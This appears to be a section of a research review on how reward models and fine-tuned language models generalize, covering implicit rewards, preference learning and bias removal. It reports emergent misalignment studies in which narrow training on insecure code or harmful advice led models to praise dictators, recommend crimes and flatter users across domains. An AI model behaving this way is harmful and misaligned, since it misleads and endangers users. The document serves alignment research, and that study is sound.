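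For an implicit reward model, the change in a new response's score is a sum over every pairing of a word in that response with a word in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two words' contexts by a coefficient that depends on the words. The coefficient is positive when the new word matches a word in the chosen response, but it can be negative when the words differ and either could have filled the same place. This is because probabilities must sum to one, so making "yes" more likely at some point in a sentence tends to make "certainly" less likely there. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

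In a simplified setting with fixed hidden states and one-word responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of words absent from its training responses. An explicit model ranks such a pair correctly whenever the smallest-weight solution above does.

They tested the prediction on 120 statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the responses were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than the 50% in the theorem, so the implicit models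 had learned to rank the new words backwards.

The next experiment used six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 comparisons of ordinary chatbot responses. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Translated into French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Translated into Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
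| Math (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Math (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit models were more accurate on all the chat responses, including the paraphrases and translations. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording. But both kinds lost about the same amount of accuracy when responses were paraphrased (6.5 and 6.7 percentage points), and explicit models lost much more when responses were translated. The implicit models' main weakness here was low accuracy on the original test pairs. The researchers attribute this to wording too, since new responses from the same source express similar content in different words.

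Training on math problems gave stronger evidence. Explicit and implicit reward models both reached 97% on new problems from RewardMATH, the dataset they were trained on. On the RewardBench math problems, explicit models scored 98.8% and implicit models only 51.5%.

The last three rows of the table show that explicit models do not always generalize better. After training on chat, implicit models did much better on RewardBench math and somewhat better on code. The theory does not predict this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause an open question. Perhaps the direction an explicit model learns from chat responses reflects their general quality or style, which is a poor guide to whether a line of algebra is right.

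The researchers ruled out some other explanations for the implicit models' weakness. In a test with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, implicit models recognized valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than explicit models, but never produced one. This counts against the common suggestion that implicit models are weaker because they have to learn to produce good answers, while explicit models only have to recognize them. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward also did not close the accuracy gap on chat responses.

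The size of a change therefore depends on both the base model and how the reward model computes its score. For an explicit model, rewarding everything that lies in one direction of the hidden state is a small change. For an implicit model, adjusting the probabilities of particular words can be a smaller one. Generalizing through the hidden state helps when the base model groups responses by what people care about. It also allows comparisons between long chatbot answers to affect the score of the single word "Freedom".

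### Narrow training, broad behavior

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small amount of training on one task can change a language model's behavior on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original result, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

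At least two rules fit training data of this kind. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, could learn to give harmful answers in general, or to give them only about medicine. Both rules fit because the data contain no other topics. The second, narrower rule changes fewer of the model's answers, so the model would learn it if training favored the smallest change in behavior.

Other measures of simplicity favor the broad rule. It has a shorter description, because the narrow rule needs an extra condition. It may also take a smaller change to the weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules and found the broad one more efficient and more stable. This is close to what simplicity relative to a base model predicts, if "efficient" means that the rule fits the data with a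 small change to the weights and "stable" means that the fit survives small disturbances.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs that avoided the broad solution. They trained one model on one dataset of risky financial advice, using 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. They looked for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but did clearly less harm elsewhere. On their 320 questions, the largest such advantage was only about two points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the broad solution is hard to avoid by accident. But the schedules all had the same objective and ended with similar losses, so they may all have led to the same solution.

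Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread across five language models. They trained each model on harmful advice in one domain and compared the rate of harmful answers there with the rate in other domains. The two rates followed approximately

z(rate in new domain) = a + b × z(rate in training domain)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope b describes how strongly the behavior spreads.

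For a given pair of domains, roughly the same line often fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so the harmful behavior spread less only when the model learned less. Weight decay and limits on the complexity of the weight changes also had little effect on the slope, which varied by at most 0.13 in tests on one model. Favoring small or simple weight changes therefore made little difference to how far the behavior spread.

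Which layers the researchers trained mattered more. For the spread of harmful advice from medical to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If the harmful rate on medical questions rises from 50% to 84%, a rate on do-it-yourself questions that starts at 20% rises to about 42% with the steeper slope and about 32% with the shallower one. The easiest solution therefore depends on which parts of the network can change during training.

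Sycophancy spread even more readily. Models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained to flatter users in one domain did so about as often in other domains, whichever layers were trained. If reward models generalize similarly, comparisons that favor agreement on a few topics could bias their scores on every topic.

### Characters from pretraining

A broad solution could be easy to learn because the base model already represents harmful characters, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen that representation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) provides evidence for this from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features. The researchers trained it on the pretrained version of GPT-4o and found a feature that could steer the model toward misalignment. They call it a "toxic persona" feature because the pretraining documents that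 activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

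Nadaf tested whether such a structure is necessary in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model identical responses, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the hidden states differed. Four unrelated domains shared much of the same small set of directions. Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

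However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. The experiment therefore shows that training used an existing representation, but not that it favored a broad solution over an equally available narrow one.

A better test would change the base model and then repeat the same narrow training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind using system prompts, the instructions that set up how a model should behave. It measures how far apart a model's internal representations are under different prompts. The experiment first used unrelated web data to train a model to respond under one prompt as it would under the default. This brought the two representations closer together, and behavior learned in later training under that prompt spread more widely. The result is good evidence that existing representations affect how far new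 behavior spreads, though it concerns spread between prompts rather than between topics.

### Other explanations for the spread

Fine-tuning may also weaken good behavior rather than strengthen bad behavior. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active in misaligned models and reactivating them could restore good behavior. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. Some of the effect may therefore come from models forgetting their safety training. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models that never had safety training.

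The effect of the stated purpose also varies. In Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly more toward misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with a stated educational purpose. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. This difference may not be real, but if it is, it is the opposite of the original result.

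Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of harmful training worked.

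None of these experiments trained a reward model, but a fine-tuned language model and its starting point together define an implicit reward. In emergent misalignment, this reward is higher for harmful answers even on topics absent from the training data. Razin and colleagues proved that implicit rewards do not generalize to new words, but their proof assumes that hidden states stay fixed, and fine-tuning usually changes them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that harmful behavior spread less when only the last layers could change. Changes in hidden states can't fully explain the difference, however, because Razin and colleagues trained every layer in their experiments and their implicit reward models still failed on paraphrases. Those models learned from pairs of responses, while the misaligned models learned by imitating individual responses, so the form of the training data may also affect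 which generalization is easiest.

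## Which preferences are learned first and which are lost

Human comparisons reflect many preferences, such as those about tone, accuracy and safety. A reward model learns some of them early in training and others barely at all. It can miss a preference because the distinction is hard to learn or rare in the data, or because people disagree and its input doesn't identify who is judging.

### Easy distinctions come first

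Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, gave an early account of the order in which models learn preferences. For each trait, they used 500 statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. For agreeableness, one statement favors treating people with kindness and another describes enjoying arguments. They asked the language model Llama-2-7B whether each statement was something it would say, and used DPO to train it to answer "Yes" to one kind and "No" to the other.

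Im and Li call a trait more distinguishable when the hidden states for its two kinds of statement are further apart on average. Of the five traits they compared most closely, "subscribes to Buddhism" was the most distinguishable and "subscribes to average utilitarianism" the least. The loss fell faster for the more distinguishable traits, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results.

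The first training step shows why. For trait i, let bᵢ be the average hidden state of the "Yes" statements minus that of the "No" statements. If a model trains on m traits together and only its last layer can change, the first step moves the weights in the direction of

b̄ = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ) / m

and performance on trait i improves in proportion to b̄ · bᵢ. Suppose one trait's difference has length 3, another's has length 1, and the two are at right angles. The first trait then improves nine times as fast. If the two directions partly oppose each other, the first step can even make the weaker trait worse.

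Im and Li prove that when a model is trained on a single trait whose statements vary little enough, the model's decision boundary improves at a guaranteed minimum rate over a number of steps, and that this rate is higher for more distinguishable traits. When several traits are trained together, their proof covers only the first step, so the evidence that the order persists after that comes from their experiments. The experiments used one-word answers to short statements, which is a much simpler task than comparing two chatbot responses.

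Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found a consistent order in ordinary preference data too. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which a DPO model's score gap stayed above 0.4. The pairs reached this point in much the same order across 40 runs (four models, each trained on ten subsets), so the order doesn't depend only on a network's random starting point or the particular pairs it was trained on.

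Training on the hardest pairs also made the policies worse, as judged by a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues conclude that labeling errors are not the main cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. This rules out most of those labels being backwards, but if half were wrong, flipping them all would still leave half wrong. The effect of model size is better evidence. The best share of the data to train on, starting with the easiest pairs, rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, so some of the hard pairs evidently contain distinctions that a larger model can use.

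A preference can also be slow to learn because of the comparison data, whether or not the learner is a neural network. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the amount of data a learner needs depends on the margin, meaning how strongly people prefer one response, and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to each other. If people choose a response 90% of the time, fewer than ten labels usually reveal the preference. If they choose it 55% of the time, the lead takes about 400 labels to reach two standard errors.

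*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also finds that pairs with small quality gaps produce slower training and weaker rewards, but argues they are still informative. Discarding them may improve the average result but also remove the only evidence about a subtle preference.

A preference that a model learns late is not necessarily lost. In Im and Li's experiments, each statement tested one trait, so a model that had learned the easy trait still made errors on statements about the other, which later training could correct. A preference is more likely to be lost when an easy and a hard feature predict the same label, which is when gradient starvation occurs.

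### Preferences visible on the surface

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models learn style, which is easy to detect, at the expense of the qualities developers care about. It compared two versions of a small open reward model. Both had trained on three general datasets, and one had also trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to label the responses in 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then used a regression to estimate each feature's "feature imprint", which is how much it added to the reward with the others held fixed.

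| Feature | Imprint before training on Anthropic's data | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (target) | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence (spoiler) | 1.40 | 0.81 |

The target feature came to affect the reward more than the stylistic one did, although eloquence still increased the reward. The regression included refusals as a separate feature, so the harmlessness imprint is probably more than a reward for refusing. However, this result depends on one language model's labels, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when they used a different model.

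Training raised the reward model's agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%. It still ranked 26% of the pairs the wrong way, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. If these labels are as noisy as those in the retest described earlier, even a perfect model would agree with only about 80% of them. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the responses in 73% of the pairs. Where it preferred one response, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Many of the apparent failures may therefore be due to doubtful labels, unless GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models make the same mistakes.

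In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined the comparisons themselves. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the numerical representations of the two responses in each pair. This broke the difference into 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated its effect on human choices after accounting for length. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding.

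These few features predicted the choices about two-thirds as well as a reward model did, measured by improvement over chance. Directness and formatting mattered in every dataset. In the Community Alignment dataset, being direct and on-topic raised a response's chance of winning by 36 percentage points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. On subjective questions, then, much of what reward models learn consists of differences a reader could spot quickly.

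Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. A preference can be lost before anyone labels a pair: if both responses in every pair are equally formal, no learner can find out whether people like formality. The PRISM dataset contains responses from 21 language models, which differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment contains sets of four responses from one model that was asked for diverse values, so its pairs differ more in content.

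### Preferences that take knowledge to judge

The benchmark *RewardBench 2* tests several kinds of judgment separately. In five of its six subsets, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In the sixth, Ties, it must score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another. The table summarizes the 2025 results for 15 reward models among the top 21 entries and excludes language models prompted to act as judges.

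| Subset | What the reward model has to recognize | Median score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | An answer that addresses the request | 95.4 | 86.5–98.4 |
| Safety | When to comply and when to refuse | 93.1 | 88.4–96.9 |
| Ties | Several equally good answers | 79.4 | 67.4–88.9 |
| Factuality | An answer without factual errors | 76.2 | 68.7–84.6 |
| Math | A correct solution | 69.9 | 61.7–77.6 |
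| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys an exact constraint | 42.8 | 35.0–66.3 |

Reward models do best on relevance and safety and worst on exact constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". The high scores may partly reflect surface patterns, since Ravuru and Srivastava found that length predicts the right answer in the Focus subset, which tests relevance, and apologetic language predicts it in the Safety subset. They found no such pattern in the subset on precise instructions.

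Such a constraint, like the correctness of a sum, is easy for a short program to check but highly sensitive to small changes. We would therefore expect low scores from a bias toward low sensitivity. But the scores may also be low because few training comparisons depend on constraints like this and because language models read text as tokens rather than letters.

For math, the base model matters most. In controlled training runs, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters outperformed ones built on Llama models with 70 billion, and neither of two preference datasets had a clear advantage. The choice of dataset mattered more on other subsets, where one dataset helped more with factuality and the other with focus and safety. Both results fit the earlier calculation, in which a learner relies on a core feature only to the extent that it can detect that feature. Better preference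 data can teach a reward model to score correct algebra higher, but it may do little to help the model tell which algebra is correct.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

People often recognize a good story or an elegant proof without being able to say what makes it good. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied such preferences using 317 million real judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes, prizes and acceptances. They compared three ways of predicting the judgments:

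- programs that measure the text, such as by counting the tests that a piece of code passes
- the same programs plus criteria written in words, which a language model applies
- a network trained on the texts and judgments themselves

The written criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, math, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The uncaptured share was larger for work that was novel, clearly written or surprising. Spangher and colleagues removed features they judged spurious and estimated the value of criteria they had failed to find, but they do not claim that all of the uncaptured share is unspoken human knowledge.

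The network that recovered more of these preferences was an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, so a preference that people can't describe briefly may still be learnable from examples. Developers may instead lose such preferences when they replace human judgments with written criteria. As the researchers gave stated criteria more weight in a preference model, the model lost more of the unstated preference, but the reverse did not happen.

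### Preferences that depend on context

Some features are good in one setting and bad in another. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The annotators were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as center or left-leaning.

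At least two rules fit such data: "sustainability is bad" and "sustainability is bad when it is off topic". They differ only on requests where sustainability is relevant. If those requests are rare, a learner that favors simple rules may adopt the first, which has one fewer condition. Movva and colleagues present this as a risk, not as a failure they observed in a trained reward model. They note a similar risk in Anthropic's data, where people tended to reject uncertain answers, so a reward model could learn to penalize all uncertainty.

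In other cases, the relevant context is missing from the reward model's input. Annotators of Anthropic's data tended to reject responses that complied with violent or illegal requests. On the public comparison site LMArena, however, refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Reddit users liked jokes that annotators elsewhere disliked. A developer who mixes these datasets gives the reward model conflicting labels without identifying which group produced each one.

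Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not in the reward model's input. They studied it using Anthropic's data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The jailbreak rate below is how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

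| Labels used in training | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lost some performance on each objective because it had to assign one score to a response that was helpful by one standard and harmful by the other.

### Preferences held by a minority

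When the hidden context is the annotator's identity, a reward model has to combine different people's preferences into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting score that measures how often an option would beat a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a learner that can represent any function.

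The result follows from how the Bradley–Terry loss behaves at its minimum. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the scores r settle where each option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins must get the highest score.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their own ranking.

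| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If we set C's score to 0, the best fit gives A about 1.2 and B about 1.5. The reward model then predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time.

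The outcome also depends on how often annotators compare each pair, even if their preferences stay the same. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss weights the error on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. In the example, if annotators compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B get equal scores. If they compare A with B more often than that, A gets the highest score.

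Ranking B first could be a sensible compromise, since nobody puts B last, while 40% of people put A last. The more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of the comparisons go against it.

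Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. The standard method ranks options by average value in some cases, such as when the differences between people act like the same random noise on every option. Differences that come from minority needs rarely act this way, because those needs concern particular options.

Real annotators also differ. In the Community Alignment dataset, they varied most in whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

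A Bradley–Terry model does not erase such a minority immediately. If 82% of people always chose the list and 18% always chose the paragraph, the list would score about 1.5 points higher, and the size of this gap would reflect the disagreement. Most of the loss comes when developers optimize a policy against the scores. A policy that started out equally likely to write either version would end up writing lists 82% of the time with a KL penalty coefficient β of 1. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of lists would be almost four million to one. Best-of-N sampling would give everyone the list whenever the samples included both versions.

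### Simplicity or averaging?

Simplicity bias and averaging can both make a reward model ignore a preference, but they have different remedies. If the distinction is hard or rare, a larger model, longer training or more comparisons that isolate it may help. Gao and colleagues, for example, found that larger models benefit from harder pairs. None of these changes would alter the ranking in the example with A, B and C. The theorem already assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent any function, so even a learner with no simplicity bias would put B first.

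To avoid averaging conflicting preferences, a reward model needs information about who is judging, or by what standard. Movva and colleagues gave a preference model a separate weight for how much each annotator favors lists over paragraphs, and learned it from up to 16 of that person's conversations. This slightly improved predictions of the person's other choices.

Researchers can look for signs of context that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the content of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

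Training labels alone can also explain why a reward model fails to learn a preference. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena data chose the correct response 8.9% of the time on the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, far below chance. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which people had favored an unsafe answer over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2%. The original model had learned what those users chose, so neither simplicity nor averaging is needed to explain its failure.

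The two causes can also interact. If a reward model's input identifies who is judging, the model can in principle learn that a small group has different preferences. But "lists are better, except for these people" is a more complex rule than "lists are better", and few comparisons show the exception. A simplicity bias could then keep the model from learning a minority preference even though it has the necessary information.

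## What happens when a known bias is removed

Removing a bias can also show why a reward model had it. If the model relied on length because it couldn't judge correctness well, removing the length bias should leave it no better at judging correctness. If relying on length had kept it from learning to judge correctness, retraining it on data where length doesn't help should improve its judgment.

### Subtracting a direction

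Fein and colleagues edited finished reward models without retraining them. To find a length direction, they took the average final hidden state for verbose correct answers to math problems, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the result to have length 1. If p is this direction, the edit replaces each hidden state h with

h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this removes the entire component of h along p. If the score is a linear function u · h, the edit changes it by −(u · p)(p · h), which is the same as adjusting the weights of the final linear layer. The rest of the network processes the text as before.

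The direction from math problems also worked on other material. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's reward and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The edit had the opposite effect on the newer models, which tend to penalize verbose correct answers. It raised the Skywork Llama model's correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, but that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

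The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. On math problems, the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five models chose better answers by a measure that adjusts for length. The researchers built a new length direction from AlpacaEval responses for that test, so one direction may not suit every kind of text.

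The small gain in math accuracy is unsurprising because there was little length bias left to remove, and subtracting a bias adds no information about correctness. In the earlier example of base model A, length accounted for 0.9 of a score gap of 1 and correctness for 0.1. Subtracting length would make that reward model rank short correct answers first, but only by 0.1. A policy trained with the same KL penalty would then respond only weakly to correctness.

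A direction can also carry useful information, so removing it can do harm. In the test with confidence labels described earlier, subtracting the confidence directions at α = 1 raised the correlation between high confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model. For the Skywork Llama model, the same edit reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13, and only a weaker edit avoided the damage. Agreement with the user was even harder to correct, because every version of the edit did some harm, such as removing helpful agreement.

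### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, added to training with a random label. Moya and colleagues proposed ties as a remedy for the spurious weights in their equilibrium analysis. To see how they work, suppose two tied responses differ in length but not in correctness, and the model's score gap between them is m. Each response wins half the time, so the average loss is

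−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m) ≈ 0.69 + m²/8

This is lowest when the gap is zero. Because the responses are equally correct, the weight on correctness does not affect m, so the tie penalizes only the weight on length. An ordinary penalty on large weights shrinks every weight and, as Bombari and Mondelli showed, can increase reliance on a spurious feature. The labels have to be random, because if the longer response always won the ties, the model would learn to prefer longer responses.

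Let α now stand for the share of ordinary pairs in the training data. Let λ be the mean square of the spurious differences in those pairs, and s² the mean square in the ties. Under the linear approximation, and if these values are the same for every spurious feature, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s²)

If a quarter of the pairs are ties and s² is five times λ, the bound is 0.375. Lowering it to 0.1 would require about 64% of the pairs to be ties, and it would reach zero only if every pair were a tie.

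In the earlier example where the network reads correctness with a noise variance of 1, it puts a weight of 0.39 on that reading and 0.37 on length. With the same mixture of ties, the weight on length falls to 0.12, and the weight on the reading rises to 0.46 to compensate. This assumes that the network reads two tied responses as equally correct. If a change in length disturbs that reading, the random labels penalize the weight on the reading too.

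Moya and colleagues tested ties on a small neural network that received a scrambled mixture of core and spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlation, a network trained only on ordinary pairs was right about 25% of the time, and more data did not help. Training with ties raised accuracy on these reversed pairs to about 70% without reducing accuracy on familiar pairs, though only with larger datasets. Much of the network's reliance on spurious features remained, as its accuracy still differed by about 45 points depending on whether those features favored the better or worse response, compared with 70 points without ties.

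They also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other fields only correlated with quality in training.

| Correlation between the other fields and quality | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 92% |
| Removed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

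The model trained with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, possibly because its remaining weight on the spurious fields was small. With a small weight, fields that run consistently opposite to quality would shrink every score gap without changing which hotel scores higher, while fields unrelated to quality would add noise that can reverse close comparisons.

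### Choosing the ties

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, which builds on the earlier work on ties, Moya and colleagues calculated how much each tie would reduce spurious reliance. Some ties increase this reliance. The effect depends on the size of the score gap and on whether the tie pushes the weights in a useful direction once the rest of the model has adjusted.

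Calculating the full effect requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. A cheaper method uses only the gap m. If the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a gap of 2 helps about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2. Developers can therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, keep those with the largest gaps, and retrain from scratch.

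The researchers tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model, using a version of the hotel task and an emoji task. In the emoji task, the safe response in each pair was always the better one, and it usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Under the reversed correlation, accuracy was 74.6% on hotels and 59.3% on emojis with 500 randomly chosen ties, and 92.1% and 68.4% with the 500 largest-gap ties. The method that needs fewer resources did as well as the one that needs more on hotels, and better on emojis.

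Both methods require changing the spurious feature while keeping the response equally good. Deleting emojis is easy, but it is much harder to shorten an explanation or make it less agreeable without changing its quality. When the spurious feature is unknown, Moya and colleagues suggest making tie-like pairs from responses to different requests, but building reliable ties automatically is still an open problem.

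The success of ties is weak evidence about why a bias arose. In the second hotel task, quality includes a random term that isn't listed in any field, and the spurious fields correlate with overall quality. If those fields also correlate with the random term, they help predict the labels in ways that price, distance and rating can't, and even a learner with no simplicity bias would use them. Ties would also counteract a preference that annotators really hold, because the developer decides which responses count as equally good.

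### Changing the training objective

Another approach is to discourage reliance on surface features during reward model training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduced a method called PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of that name). It minimizes

average of −log σ(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each surface feature)

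K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar surface features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The first term therefore pushes the two scores slightly further apart when the surface features are similar. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments, this strengthens the correction from a pair by at most about 10%, so the second term probably has a larger effect.

The developer has to choose the features. Ye and colleagues measured length, vocabulary and tone, and had a language model rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. As written, the objective penalizes correlation with all of these features, including helpfulness, which developers presumably want to reward.

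PRISM reduced the reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy to nearly zero on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses as well as their content. Yet its accuracy fell from 90.6% on the easy pairs to 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing, on the hard ones, where surface cues are least reliable. A reward can therefore have almost no correlation with a surface feature across a whole benchmark and still depend on style in individual comparisons. Ye and colleagues also found that policies trained or selected with PRISM won more often against GPT-4 than policies from three other reward models, and kept their responses to a moderate length.

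Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to remove spurious features without naming them. Their method splits the hidden state into two parts, computes the reward from the first, and trains the network so that the second contains nothing that predicts the labels. They report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But length often does predict the labels, so this training rule alone would move information about length into the first part, where it can affect the reward. The method also penalizes the amount of information in the first part. This penalty may remove some spurious features, but it is itself a preference for simplicity.

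Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, changed how much each comparison counts. They used fixed rules to rewrite the chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone, and measured how far its lead over the rejected response moved. The weight of the pair is

max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where sensitivity is the average movement plus a penalty if the rejected response takes the lead. If a lead of 1.2 falls to 1.0, the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. If it falls to −0.3, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

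In the earlier made-up dataset, the correct answer was longer in 90 pairs and shorter in 10. If this method gave each of the 90 pairs a weight of 0.1 and left the other 10 at 1, the 90 pairs would count as 9. Preferring the longer answer would then match 47% of the weighted labels, while preferring the correct answer would still match all of them.

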